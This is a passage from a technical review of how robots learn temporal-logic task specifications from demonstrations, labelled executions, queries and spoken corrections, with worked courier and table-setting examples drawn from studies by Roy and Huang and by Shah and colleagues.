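Adding a conjunct ψ to a formula φ can remove traces from the accepted set but never add any, because φ ∧ ψ accepts a trace only if φ and ψ both accept it. So even if the learner chooses ψ badly, the new formula still rejects every trace that φ rejected.

*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) uses this property to add a missing requirement to a simulated robot's task. The robot moves on a grid and already has the task of reaching a recharging tile without touching lava. The missing requirement is that after stepping in water, it must visit a drying tile before recharging. A human operator conveys this with five demonstrations. The learner holds the known task fixed and searches 930 formulas for a requirement to add. It finds exactly the missing one in about 95 seconds.

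The 930 candidates included odd ones, such as "the robot should be wet before entering lava". If the learner had chosen that one, the robot would still have stayed out of the lava, because the original conjunct forbids entering it. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues contrast this with a numerical reward they learned for the lava task on one map. When they removed one recharging tile, the route with the highest total reward led through the lava.

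Rejected traces also lead to added conjuncts. Raha and colleagues describe a robot that empties office wastebins and has learned F(o ∧ F X c), "visit the office and, later, the container". In two new rejected traces, the robot visits both places in the right order but crosses a wet area on the way. Adding G ¬w, "never enter the wet area", rules out both traces. The earlier accepted trace still satisfies the formula because the robot stays out of the wet area.

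Adding a conjunct cannot fix a hypothesis that rejects a trace the person accepts, because the new formula would still reject it. If the person accepts {p};∅;{d} and the hypothesis is the next-step rule, the learner has to weaken the hypothesis, for example by adding an alternative with "or". It can also narrow the condition of an if-then rule. Zhang and colleagues take the rule G(XrayMode → SpreaderIn) for a radiation therapy machine, where the spreader is a part that protects the patient from the full X-ray beam. The rule is too strict while the machine is switching modes with the beam off, so ATLAS weakens it to G(XrayMode ∧ Fired → SpreaderIn). Adding "and" to the "if" part weakens the formula because the rule then applies in fewer situations. Zhang and colleagues restricted the search to changes that can only weaken the rule, and ATLAS solved 53 of 78 such problems within three minutes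 each.

Even when strengthening the formula is right, each requirement added by conjunction leaves fewer acceptable executions, and a few bad requirements can rule out every execution the robot is able to carry out. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues checked that the combined task in their example was still achievable.

### Keeping every candidate

Both preferences above make the learner choose one formula from little evidence. Roy and Huang's learner instead stores the version space, meaning every formula in the searched class that agrees with all labels so far. When the person labels a new trace, the learner evaluates each stored formula on it and deletes those that disagree with the label, so it doesn't need a new search.

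The five formulas below agree with the courier's first two labels, which mark {p};{d} as acceptable and {p};{p};{d} as unacceptable. Each is listed with its verdicts on three further traces. A negated proposition counts as one symbol in a formula's size.

| Formula | Size | {p};∅;{d} | ∅;{p};{d} | {p};∅;{p};{d} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X d | 2 | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| X ¬p | 2 | accepts | rejects | accepts |
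| G(p → X d) | 5 | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| G(p → X ¬p) | 5 | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| G(p → X(¬p U d)) | 7 | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| *The person's judgement* | | acceptable | acceptable | unacceptable |

The first new label rules out X d and G(p → X d), the second X ¬p, and the third G(p → X ¬p). Only the one-at-a-time rule is left in the table. A real version space is much larger and would still contain G(p → X G ¬p), "at most one pickup per errand", which fits all five labels and is one symbol shorter than the target.

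The choice of questions therefore matters, and Roy and Huang's learner makes that choice itself. After some initial labels, it proceeds as follows:

1. It builds formulas in order of size, combining smaller ones into larger ones, and stores those consistent with the labels. A smallest one becomes the hypothesis.
2. It takes another stored formula, called a rival, and looks for a distinguishing trace, which one of the two accepts and the other rejects.
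3. If no such trace exists, the two formulas are equivalent. The learner drops the rival without asking anything.
4. Otherwise it asks the person to label the trace. Either answer refutes the hypothesis or the rival. If it refutes the hypothesis, the rival takes its place.
5. It deletes every stored formula that disagrees with the answer, then returns to step 2. When no rival is left, it moves on to the next larger class of formulas.

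The learner first searches a pool of short traces for one that distinguishes the formulas. If none does, it reads possible traces one step at a time and tracks what each formula still requires. For example, after {p}, the next-step rule requires a delivery immediately, while the one-at-a-time rule requires one before the next pickup. An empty step violates the first requirement but leaves the second open, and a delivery then satisfies the second. This gives the trace {p};∅;{d}, and no shorter trace separates the two rules.

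Roy and Huang proved that if the target is in the searched class and the learner compares its hypothesis with every rival, the learner ends with a formula equivalent to the target. After the initial labels, it asks at most N − 1 questions, where N is the number of formulas in the class that differ in meaning. Both results hold because every answer eliminates the hypothesis or the rival, along with every equivalent formula, and a correct answer never eliminates the target.

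This bound is far too pessimistic to be useful in practice, because the class can contain millions of formulas and one answer usually deletes a large share of them. The learner generated at most 5.1 million formulas in the main experiments. If every answer halved the candidates, about 22 answers would reduce that number to one.

The experiments came close to that. Roy and Huang used 36 target formulas, 20 of them over free traces, in which any sequence of events is possible. The other 16 belonged to simulated environments: an office, a taxi service and two small worlds with a key and a locked door. In these environments, the learner could query only executions that the environment allows. As in the courier run, a program given the target formula labelled every trace correctly. With exhaustive comparison, the learner identified all 36 targets in each of five runs per target.

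On free traces, the learner used 16.2 labels on average, 6.2 more than the ten it started with. The average rose with the size of the target, from 10.6 labels at size 2 to 20.9 at size 7, and the hardest run took 32. In the environments, the average was 12.5 labels, which Roy and Huang report as 2.5 beyond the initial ten. Some of these runs used only five labels, so their initial samples must have been smaller than ten, and the learner presumably asked slightly more than 2.5 follow-up questions on average. The order in which the learner considered rivals changed the average number of labels by at most 3%.

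These numbers are encouraging for anyone who would have to answer the questions, but the test conditions were favorable. A single wrong label from a real person could eliminate the target, and a few could leave the version space empty. The learner was also given the target's size to within one symbol. Without this, it would have to search larger classes of formulas, which grow quickly. Allowing up to nine symbols instead of eight raised the count in one run to 31.4 million, and the run took 70 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes of memory.

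### When to stop asking

A learner can have the right formula long before it has reason to stop. Roy and Huang also tried a version that used a SAT solver to produce rival formulas one by one instead of storing them. With a limit of nine symbols, only two of eight runs finished within ten minutes, and with ten symbols none did. Yet in all 16 runs the hypothesis was already equivalent to the target. The solver kept producing rewritten versions of formulas that the learner had already dealt with.

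Roy and Huang tested a rule that lets the learner stop sooner. The learner compares its hypothesis with only the three highest-ranked rivals and stops if none of them leads to a question. How well this works depends on the ranking. When the learner put the rivals that behaved most like the hypothesis first, it found the target in only 64 of 100 runs on free traces, because the top three were often the same formula written differently. When it put the rivals whose distinguishing traces divided the version space most evenly first, it succeeded in all 100 runs on free traces but only 64 of 80 in the environments. Exhaustive comparison needed at most about four more labels on average, which seems a small amount of extra work for a guarantee.

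A learner that stops early can still test its final hypothesis on random executions. Suppose the hypothesis is wrong on more than a fraction ε of the executions drawn from some distribution. The probability that P independent tests all miss the error is then at most (1 − ε)^P, which is at most e^(−εP). Setting ε = ln(1/δ)/P keeps this probability at or below δ. With 60 tests and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.05, so a hypothesis that is wrong on more than 5% of executions would pass all 60 tests at most one time in twenty.

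Such tests worked well on free traces, where 60 tests caught all 44 wrong hypotheses that the three-rival rule had produced. In the environments, 60 tests caught three of the rule's 135 wrong hypotheses. With 300 tests, the number caught rose to 21: all 15 from the key-and-door worlds, six of the 105 from the office and none of the 15 from the taxi service.

The wrong hypotheses that escaped detection easily met the 5% standard, erring at most 0.2% of the time on 20,000 further random executions. The problem is that the tests used robots that chose their actions at random, and such a robot rarely fetches coffee and then takes it to the right room. If random walks almost never complete a task, a formula that rejects everything will agree with the target on almost all of them. A robot that plans with the formula instead heads for the executions that the formula accepts, and we can learn very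 little about errors there from an error rate measured on random walks.

Even an exhaustive comparison within one environment shows only that two formulas agree on every execution possible there. In the taxi world, "the passenger arrives" and "the taxi picks up the passenger, who later arrives" are interchangeable, because the passenger cannot arrive without being picked up. If the same formulas were applied to a taxi that sometimes starts with a passenger on board, they could disagree, and the learner would have had no reason to prefer either.

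How far labelled traces narrow down the formula also depends on the class of formulas being searched. In an example from ten Cate and colleagues, three labelled traces completely determine p ∧ X p ("p holds at the first two steps") among formulas built only with "next" and "and". They no longer suffice if the class also allows "or". If the class has no size limit, the learner may never be able to stop, as with the ever-longer delivery deadlines described earlier.

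ten Cate and colleagues propose a different sort of question for such cases: a pattern that stands for a whole family of traces. For the courier, the pattern {p};∅*;{d} would mean a pickup, any number of empty steps, and a delivery. A person who accepts the pattern rules out every possible deadline at once. ten Cate and colleagues proved that finitely many patterns can determine any formula in a fragment built from "and", "or" and a version of "eventually" that looks only at later steps. The courier's rule falls outside this fragment because it uses "always" and "until". Whether people judge patterns as reliably as single executions is a separate question, which the theorem does not address.

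### Labelling traces or finding counterexamples

Deciding when to stop would be much easier if the person could either confirm the hypothesis or give a counterexample. Learning theorists call a request to do this an equivalence query. In a membership query, the person only judges whether a particular trace is acceptable. Angluin's 1987 L* algorithm uses both kinds of query to learn a finite automaton.

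Xu, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples*, describe how L* works. The learner fills in a table whose rows are beginnings of traces and whose columns are possible endings, using a membership query for each cell. Beginnings that behave alike under every ending in the table become one state of the automaton. For the one-at-a-time rule, part of the table looks like this:

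| Beginning | With nothing added | With {d} added |
|---|---|---|
| {d} | acceptable | acceptable |
| {p} | unacceptable | acceptable |
| {p};{p} | unacceptable | unacceptable |

The three rows differ, so they represent three states: no parcel outstanding, one parcel on board, and a rule already broken. The learner extends each beginning by every possible next step and adds a row whenever the result matches no existing row. When no more rows are needed, and beginnings with identical rows still match after the same next step, the learner builds an automaton and asks an equivalence query. A counterexample adds rows or columns, and the process repeats.

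L* finds the smallest correct automaton in time polynomial in the size of that automaton and the length of the longest counterexample. As *Query learning of derived ω-tree languages in polynomial time* (2018) recounts, Angluin later proved that no algorithm can achieve polynomial time with membership queries alone or with equivalence queries alone. Roy and Huang do not need equivalence queries because they search a bounded class of formulas, but their worst-case bound is correspondingly weak.

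Camacho and McIlraith used only equivalence queries. Their learner proposes the smallest formula consistent with its examples, receives a counterexample, and solves again. For six simple targets over three propositions, it needed five to eleven examples. According to their comparison, identifying the same behaviours as automata takes at least 22 to 42 labelled traces. But the program that answered the queries had the target formula and computed each counterexample from it. A person would have to understand the proposed formula and think of an execution that it misclassifies.

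Roy and Huang argue that people without training in logic cannot be expected to do this. Their claim is plausible and is the main reason to prefer distinguishing queries, but neither experiment involved people. The figures of 5 to 11 counterexamples and 10 to 32 labels do not show which method takes less work, because the targets differed and finding one counterexample may take longer than labelling several traces.

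A person watching a robot can also supply counterexamples without reading any formula, by objecting when something goes wrong. But these objections mostly reveal rules that are too weak. To correct a rule that is too strict, someone has to demonstrate an acceptable trace that the rule rejects, or the learner has to ask about one, as Roy and Huang's learner does.

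## How does a probabilistic learner update on a rejected execution?

A probabilistic learner gives every formula a probability and lowers it when a label contradicts the formula. The formula remains a candidate, and later labels can raise its probability again. Roy and Huang's learner instead deletes a formula as soon as one label contradicts it, so a single mistaken label can permanently remove the target formula.

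Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020) built a learner of this kind in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, and people used it to teach a robot to set a dinner table. ("Non-Markov" means that whether an action is right can depend on what happened earlier.) The person demonstrates the task twice. The robot then selects and performs executions, and the person judges whether each is acceptable.

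### Formulas made of clauses

The learner considers only formulas that join simple clauses with "and". The template comes from a 2018 paper by Shah, Kamath and colleagues, *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, and allows three kinds of clause:

- G c: the condition c holds throughout.
- F s: the robot completes the subtask s at some point.
- ¬s₂ U s₁: the robot does not complete s₂ before s₁.

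The last two kinds can also depend on a condition fixed at the start. For example, a dessert spoon may be required only if there is dessert.

This class is narrower than the ones in the previous section. It can't express the courier's one-at-a-time rule, because the template has no clause for something that must follow every pickup. But the restriction lets the learner measure how strict a formula is by counting its clauses.

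Each formula starts with a prior probability, the learner's belief in it before seeing any evidence. The 2018 paper defines the prior through a program that generates random formulas. The program includes each possible clause of the first two kinds with probability 0.8 and draws the orderings from a random graph. There are usually too many formulas to list, so the learner estimates their probabilities by sampling. At each step, it randomly proposes a formula to replace its current one. If the proposal is more probable given the labels, the learner moves to it. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the proposal's probability divided by the current formula's. Over thousands of steps, the share of samples that land on a formula approximates its probability.

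### How much a label counts

By Bayes' theorem, a formula's new probability is proportional to its old probability times a likelihood, which measures how well the formula explains the labelled trace. The true likelihood depends on how the person and the robot behave, which the learner doesn't know. Shah and colleagues instead make the crude assumption that every combination of true and false clauses is equally likely. A formula with N clauses has 2^N combinations, and the formula is true in only one of them.

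The likelihoods come from counting executions. If M executions are possible, a formula with N clauses accepts M/2^N of them and rejects the other M(2^N − 1)/2^N.

1. If the person accepts a trace and the formula accepts it too, the trace is one of M/2^N acceptable executions. Treating these as equally likely gives each a likelihood of 2^N/M.
2. If the person rejects a trace and the formula rejects it too, the trace is one of M(2^N − 1)/2^N unacceptable executions. The likelihood is 2^N/(M(2^N − 1)).
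3. If the person and the formula disagree, the likelihood would be zero in a world without mistakes. The learner uses a small positive number ε instead, on the same scale.

M is the same for every formula, so it drops out of any comparison. That leaves these weights:

| Clauses in the formula | Both accept the trace: 2^N | Both reject the trace: 2^N/(2^N − 1) | Label and formula disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
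| 1 | 2 | 2 | ε |
| 2 | 4 | 1.33 | ε |
| 3 | 8 | 1.14 | ε |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.001 | ε |

(The equation for rejected traces in the 2020 paper carries the label for an accepted one, but the text beside it gives the count of 2^N − 1 combinations used here.)

An accepted trace favours strict formulas, because each additional clause doubles the weight of a formula that accepts it. This is a version of what the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum called the size principle. If the looser rule were right, an execution that breaks the stricter one should eventually appear. Good demonstrations can never eliminate the formula "true", but the learner can still come to favour stricter formulas, because "true" has no clauses and its weight stays at 1 while theirs grow with every demonstration they accept.

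A rejected trace mainly penalises the formulas that accept it, reducing their weight to ε. It hardly distinguishes between the formulas that reject it, especially if they have many clauses.

The assumption of equally likely combinations exaggerates the evidence for fixed orders. The template has one clause for each pair in a sequence, so a fixed order for five objects takes ten clauses. One demonstration in that order therefore favours "place all five in this order" over "place all five" by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024. But five objects can be placed in only 120 orders, so if the person chose an order at random, the factor should be 120. The assumption gives a larger factor because it ignores that the ten clauses are not independent. For example, if the plate comes before the bowl and the bowl before the fork, the plate has to come before the fork.

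### Setting the table

Shah and colleagues illustrate the learner with a fork, a bowl and a plate, and two candidate formulas:

- φ1 = G ¬Fork ∧ F Bowl ∧ (¬Bowl U Plate), with prior probability 0.3. The robot never places the fork, places the bowl at some point, and places the plate before the bowl.
- φ2 = G ¬Fork ∧ F Bowl, with prior probability 0.7. This drops the requirement about the plate.

φ1 entails φ2: every execution that satisfies φ1 also satisfies φ2. (The paper states this the other way round, evidently by mistake, since placing only the bowl satisfies φ2 but not φ1.)

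To find the probability that an execution is acceptable, the learner adds up the probabilities of the formulas that accept it.

| Execution | φ1 | φ2 | Probability that it is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, then bowl | accepts | accepts | 1 |
| Bowl only | rejects | accepts | 0.7 |
| Any execution with the fork | rejects | rejects | 0 |

If nobody is there to judge, the robot chooses the execution most likely to be acceptable, so it places the plate and then the bowl. It follows the stricter formula even though the looser one is more than twice as probable.

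If the person can answer a question, the robot instead performs the execution whose probability of being acceptable is closest to 0.5, a strategy called uncertainty sampling. Placing the plate and then the bowl would teach the robot nothing, because both formulas accept it, so the robot places only the bowl. To plan such a query, the robot tracks what each formula still requires after every action. Once the bowl is on the table without the plate, φ1 can no longer be satisfied and φ2 requires only that the fork stay off. The robot looks for a sequence of actions that ends in this state.

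Suppose the person rejects the bowl-only table, and let ε be 0.01. The trace violates φ1, which has three clauses, so the weight of φ1 is 8/7. The trace satisfies φ2, so the weight of φ2 is 0.01.

- φ1: 0.3 × 8/7 ≈ 0.343
- φ2: 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007

Dividing by the sum, 0.350, gives φ1 a probability of about 0.98, so a single rejection has made an initially unlikely formula almost certain.

### When two labels contradict each other

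Suppose the robot later repeats the execution and the person accepts it, perhaps because the first answer was a slip. Now φ1 disagrees with the label and has weight 0.01, while φ2 has two clauses and weight 4.

- φ1: 0.343 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0034
- φ2: 0.007 × 4 = 0.028

φ2 ends with a probability of about 0.89. One might expect the two labels to cancel and return it to 0.7, but the acceptance outweighs the rejection. The rejection multiplied the odds in favour of φ1 by (8/7)/0.01, which is about 114. The acceptance multiplied the odds in favour of φ2 by 4/0.01, which is 400. The net effect is a factor of 3.5 in favour of φ2. The order of the labels makes no difference, because the learner multiplies the same four weights either way.

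The imbalance comes from the assumption about combinations. Only a quarter of all executions satisfy φ2, so an accepted execution that satisfies it is fairly strong evidence for φ2. But a rejected execution that violates φ1 is only weak evidence for φ1, because seven eighths of all executions violate it.

A different ε wouldn't change the result. Each formula either accepts or rejects the trace, so it disagrees with exactly one of the two labels, which multiplies its probability by ε once. The remaining factor is 2^N for formulas that accept the trace and at most 2 for formulas that reject it. A pair of contradictory labels therefore acts as a weak acceptance, and it most favors the longest formulas that accept the trace.

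The size principle is hard to justify when the robot chose the execution. It makes sense for demonstrations because the person chooses them from the acceptable executions, and a stricter specification leaves fewer to choose from. For a query, the robot chooses the execution and the person only labels it, so the likelihood should depend only on how often people label executions correctly.

*Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) describes an alternative that fits this case. A formula has weight 1 − ε if it agrees with the label and ε if it doesn't, regardless of its length. With ε = 0.01, the first rejection again raises φ1 to about 0.98, but the later acceptance brings φ2 back to exactly 0.7. However, the alternative did worse at learning from demonstrations. In a simulated task with a fixed order of four waypoints, it favoured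 simple formulas that every demonstration satisfied but left out much of the specification. A learner could use the first likelihood for demonstrations and the second for answers to its own questions.

### Confident and wrong

Shah and colleagues tested their learner in a simulation with up to five waypoints to visit and up to five threats to avoid. In each run they drew a target formula at random and gave the learner two correct demonstrations. They then compared three ways of continuing:

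- the learner chose queries by uncertainty sampling, and the simulated teacher labelled them;
- the learner took random actions, and the teacher labelled the results;
- the teacher gave more correct demonstrations and no labels on the learner's own executions.

The experiment used one to six queries, with 200 runs for each number and a new target in every run. All three methods were meant to receive the same number of executions. The score was the number of clauses shared by the learned formula and the target, divided by the number that appear in either, averaged over the learner's belief. If the target were φ2 and the learner were certain of φ1, the score would be 2/3.

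Uncertainty sampling gave the highest median similarity, and its lead grew with the number of executions. The learner that received only demonstrations ended up about as certain as the one that asked questions, but its belief was less accurate.

Shah and colleagues suggest that repeated demonstrations produce something like confirmation bias, and the table example shows how. Suppose φ2 is the target, but the person likes to put the plate down first. Each demonstration of plate, then bowl has weight 8 under φ1 and 4 under φ2, so it doubles the odds of φ1. The probability of φ1 is about 0.63 after two demonstrations and about 0.96 after six, although every demonstration was valid and the requirement doesn't exist. A single query about the bowl on its own would have revealed the mistake.

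The simulation conditions were favourable because the targets came from priors the same researchers had designed for this kind of formula, and the simulated teacher's labels were always right.

### Teaching a robot to set the table

The user study had 27 participants. Fifteen taught the robot in person, after three others dropped out because of a hardware failure. The study then moved online because of the pandemic, and twelve more people taught the robot by remote control. Eleven of the 27 had some experience with robots.

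The robot could move five objects from one table to another: a dinner plate, a small plate, a bowl, a fork and a knife. In the first task, all five had to end up on the table, with the dinner plate, the small plate and the bowl placed in that order. In the second, the dinner plate had to come before the bowl, the fork and knife were optional, and the small plate was forbidden. Each participant gave two demonstrations and judged three queries. The robot then performed the task three more times as a test.

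| | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 6 |
| Participants for whom every test execution was correct | 21 | 6 |
| Median similarity to the target | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Target was the most probable formula | 14 | 2 |
| Most probable formula differed from the target by one clause | 4 | 2 |

The median similarity across both tasks was 0.83. Five executions per person is very little teaching for a perfect test record, although 27 successes out of 27 are compatible with failure for roughly one person in ten. The result for the second task is much less certain because it comes from six people and the 95% confidence interval for its similarity runs from 0.59 to 0.99.

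### Right behaviour from a wrong formula

For 11 of the 27 participants, the learner's most probable formula was not the target, yet the robot never set the table incorrectly. One explanation is that a formula can be wrong because it is too strict. If the learner wrongly believes that the fork must come before the knife, every execution that satisfies its formula also satisfies the target, so the robot always places the fork first and still sets the table correctly. Shah, Kamath and colleagues likewise say of their own results that unnecessary orderings constrain the robot too much but do not cause incorrect behaviour.

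The robot also looks for an execution that is acceptable under as much of its belief as possible, rather than acting on its most probable formula alone. If the most probable formula lacks a requirement that less probable formulas include, the robot will usually meet the requirement anyway when doing so has no drawback. In the table example, it puts down the plate first even when the formula requiring this has a probability of only 0.3.

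The test executions could therefore reveal a requirement that the robot had missed, but were unlikely to reveal one that it had invented. An invented requirement causes trouble only when circumstances change. If the fork is missing, the clause ¬Knife U Fork can't be satisfied, because "until" requires Fork to become true eventually. The robot might then treat the task as impossible. If another program used the formula to check tables that people had set, it would reject acceptable ones. If somebody later asked for the knife to go first, no execution could satisfy both requirements.

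As with the courier's next-step rule, watching the robot work would not expose the mistake. A better test would be to ask the robot to set the table in an unusual but acceptable way, or to judge tables it did not set.

### What happens when the person is mistaken

Shah and colleagues assume that the person's assessments are perfect. This assumption was fairly safe in their study because the experimenters chose and explained the task, the final arrangement was easy to see, and participants judged each execution only after the robot had finished. Nobody gave the learner deliberately wrong labels. The study shows that people can teach a simple, agreed task with few executions, but it does not show that the learner recovers when people make mistakes.

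With uncertainty sampling, the robot asks about the executions it is most unsure of, so a wrong answer shifts its belief a long way. In the table example, if the person mistakenly rejects the bowl-only table, the probability that this execution is acceptable falls to 0.02. The robot would ask about it again if there were only two formulas, because it would still be the best question available, but with hundreds of formulas, some other execution will usually be closer to 0.5 and the robot will ask about that instead. From then on it always puts the plate down first, which looks fine, so the person has no reason to object.

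The learner also treats each label as independent evidence. If somebody gives one wrong answer in ten by accident, the other nine can outweigh it. But a participant who wrongly believes that the fork is compulsory will give the same wrong answer every time, and three such answers multiply the target's probability by ε³. A similar problem arises when the person objects to a detail that no proposition records. Stopping the robot midway is even less reliable as evidence. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, note that people's decisions to step in do not always match whether the robot is succeeding or failing.

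A larger ε makes the learner more tolerant of violations, but it can then dismiss correct evidence. Shah, Kamath and colleagues describe setting ε so that one demonstration that violates a formula offsets four that satisfy it. They tested the learner on 71 demonstrations by six people setting a table with up to eight pieces. Under a prior that favours long sequences, the most probable formula included a requirement that the fork come before the spoon. Only four demonstrations broke this rule. All four were acceptable, which showed that the order was optional, but the learner in effect treated them as mistakes.

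A learner without probabilities faces the same trade-off. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* describes a method that returns the smallest formula that misclassifies at most a chosen share of the traces. Suppose a person has accepted the courier traces {p};{d}, {p};∅;{d} and ∅;{p};{d}, and has rejected {p};{p};{d}. If the learner may misclassify one trace in four, it can return ¬d, "no delivery at the first step". This formula accepts all four traces, so the learner discards the person's only correction.

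The same paper also addresses recording errors, where the label is right but the recorded trace is wrong, for example because a sensor missed a pickup. Its learner considers every trace that differs from the recorded one in at most k entries. With k = 1, the record {p};{d} stands for itself and the four traces made by adding or removing one proposition. The new formula has to agree with the label on at least one of these five. One of them is {p};∅, a pickup without a delivery, so a formula that accepts this trace can count as correct even if it rejects the one the person actually saw.

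## How does a correction in words become a constraint?

Suppose the courier robot follows the loose rule, G(p → F d), and collects a second parcel while the first is still on board. If a person only rejects the execution, the learner needs more labels to find out why, whereas the correction "deliver the first parcel before taking another" gives the reason immediately. The learner then has to translate the sentence into a formula, and a single mistranslation can rule out the target along with thousands of other candidates.

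### From a sentence to a formula

The learner first matches words to propositions, pairing "deliver" with d and "taking" with p. No proposition matches "the first parcel", because p and d do not identify individual parcels, so the formula has to express "first" and "another" through the order of events. If the sentence mentions something that no proposition records, such as whether a parcel is fragile, the learner cannot complete this step.

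Next, the learner has to choose a formula. Even this short sentence has at least three reasonable translations:

| Reading | Formula | {p};{d};{p};{p};{d} | {p};∅ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot must deliver each parcel before picking up another | G(p → X(¬p U d)) | rejects | rejects |
| The robot must do so only with the first parcel of the errand | ¬p U (p ∧ X(¬p U d)) | accepts | rejects |
| The robot must not pick up two parcels without a delivery in between, but may keep the last one | G(p → ¬X(¬d U (p ∧ ¬d))) | rejects | accepts |

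The person probably means the one-at-a-time rule in the top row. But all three formulas accept {p};{d} and reject {p};{p};{d}, so the labels the learner probably already has do not distinguish between them. The learner would need the person to label traces such as the two in the table.

The learner must also decide whether the new formula adds to the old one, replaces it or relaxes it. If the translation is the one-at-a-time rule, adding it to the loose rule with "and" has the same effect as replacing the loose rule, because every trace that satisfies the one-at-a-time rule also satisfies the loose rule. But with the translation in the bottom row, replacing the loose rule would let the robot keep its last parcel forever, while adding to it keeps the requirement to deliver. The combined formula agrees with the one-at-a-time rule on every trace in which pickups and deliveries happen at different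 steps.

Now suppose the robot holds the next-step rule, G(p → X d), and leaves a parcel on the shelf because the customer is two steps away. The person says, "You only have to deliver it before taking another." The word "only" is the sole sign that the person wants a looser rule, but it is lost in the translation, which is again the one-at-a-time rule. Adding that rule with "and" changes nothing, because the next-step rule already implies it. The robot keeps ignoring the parcel, and no error message shows that the correction had no effect.

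Finally, the learner can check the result against its stored traces. Suppose the translation left out the "next" and produced G(p → (¬p U d)). At a step with a pickup, ¬p is false, so the "until" holds only if a delivery happens at the same step. The formula rejects {p};{d}, which the person has accepted, so the check catches the error. To catch a translation that is too weak, the learner needs traces the person has rejected. A failed check does not show whether the translation, the label or the sentence was wrong.

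An expert who knows temporal logic can avoid most of this by writing the constraint directly. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2020), in *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications*, describe a system in which an expert adds LTL requirements to a demonstrated movement. In one test, they used virtual-reality controllers to guide a PR2, a two-armed research robot, through a reaching movement. They then added two requirements, "Avoid the purple bowl" and "Visit the green cube". Both only added to the demonstration, so nobody had to work out whether they replaced anything. Demonstrating the movement avoided the tedious work of writing its shape as a formula, and the added formulas could express a prohibition, which a good demonstration cannot convey. But most people who correct a robot can't write LTL, which this method requires.

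### Ranking and pruning with hints

A sentence can constrain the formula without fully determining it. Roy and Huang let the person give hints, which are partial requirements that every acceptable execution should meet. For example, "Every pickup must be followed by a delivery" translates to G(p → F d). This rule is too weak to be the courier's final specification, but it is a correct hint because the one-at-a-time rule implies it.

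Their learner asks for hints at two levels. It begins with general questions, which the person answers with yes, no or unsure. Each question stands for a family of formulas:

| Question | Example from the family |
|---|---|
| Does anything happen that should not happen? | G ¬p |
| Is something required missing? | G(p → F d) |
| Do any events happen in the wrong order? | ¬d U p |
| Is any task left unfinished? | F d |
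| Does anything happen too often or not often enough? | G F d |

If the person answers yes, the learner asks which events they mean and what should happen to those events. A language model or some other translator then turns the answer into a formula h. Roy and Huang assume this translation is correct and do not test it.

The learner can use the answers to rank candidate formulas or to prune them. Ranking changes only the order in which the learner compares its hypothesis with the other candidates. Formulas that need the fewest edits to fit a hinted family come first, and none are removed.

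With pruning, the learner first searches only the formulas in the hinted families, then formulas that share an outermost operator with one of them, and then the whole class. If it has a translated requirement h, it starts with an even narrower group, the formulas that reject every short trace that h rejects. It moves to a wider group only if no formula in the current one agrees with all the labels.

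Roy and Huang compared the two uses on the 36 targets described earlier, with a simulated teacher and exhaustive comparison of the candidates:

| Hint | Free traces: runs that found the target | Free traces: labels | Environments: runs that found the target | Environments: labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 of 100 | 16.2 | 80 of 80 | 12.5 |
| Correct family, ranking | 100 of 100 | 16.0 | 80 of 80 | 12.4 |
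| Correct family, pruning | 100 of 100 | 14.6 | 80 of 80 | 10.5 |
| Incorrect family, ranking | 100 of 100 | 15.7 | 80 of 80 | 12.6 |
| Incorrect family, pruning | 74 of 100 | 13.7 | 43 of 80 | 8.8 |
| Incorrect requirement h, pruning | 58 of 100 | 15.1 | – | – |

Correct pruning saved 1.6 labels on free traces and 2 in the environments. The ten initial labels on free traces were fixed, so the 1.6 were saved from only about six follow-up questions. Pruning also cut the number of formulas that the learner generated by about a fifth. A correct requirement h saved a similar number of labels, lowering the average from 16.0 to 14.1 on the free-trace targets that had such a hint. However, these counts leave out the hint questions, and answering up to five general questions to avoid labelling one or two traces may not be worth the person's effort.

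Incorrect pruning cut the share of successful runs to between 54% and 74%, whereas incorrect ranking had no effect on success. The courier example shows why. Suppose the person exaggerates and says that the robot must deliver each parcel at the very next step, so h is the next-step rule. This hint rejects the trace {p};∅;{d}, which the one-at-a-time rule accepts, so pruning leaves the one-at-a-time rule out of the group. All the formulas in the group reject this trace, so it cannot distinguish any two of them, and the learner never asks about it. The learner has no reason to show the short traces that would reveal the mistake. Unless the initial labels include one of them, the next-step rule fits every answer, and the search never widens.

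If a mistaken hint affects only the ranking, the one-at-a-time rule remains a candidate. The learner may reach it late, but will eventually compare the rule with the hypothesis, query {p};∅;{d} and get the right answer. Ranking saves few labels because an exhaustive learner has to rule out every rival regardless of order. It helps more when the learner stops early. When the learner compared only three rivals per round, correct ranking hints raised the number of successful runs in the environments from 40 to 64 of 80.

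Incorrect pruning also looks efficient when measured by label count. The learner requested fewer labels with the wrong formula family than with a correct hint, because it had fewer formulas to distinguish.

A badly wrong hint can be safer than a slightly wrong one, because the learner widens the search and can recover if the initial labels contradict every formula in the hinted group. Roy and Huang made their test severe by choosing incorrect requirements that conflicted with the target on as few short traces as possible. Some of the resulting failures are harmless. In one, the target was G F a, the hint was F a and the learner returned F G a. On any non-empty finite trace, G F a and F G a both mean that a holds at the last step, so they differ only on the empty trace.

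A truthful answer can also be an incorrect hint, which is more worrying. The one-at-a-time rule needs an "until" inside an "always", and none of the families contains such a formula. The simulated teacher checks for this and answers "unsure", as it did for 10 of the 20 free-trace targets. A person watching the robot collect two parcels might well answer that events happen in the wrong order, which is a sensible description of the problem but sends the learner to a family that does not contain the target. To guard against this, the learner could prune first and then ask about at least one trace that the hint excludes, such as {p};∅;{d}, before settling on a formula.

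### Early translators, 2022 to 2024

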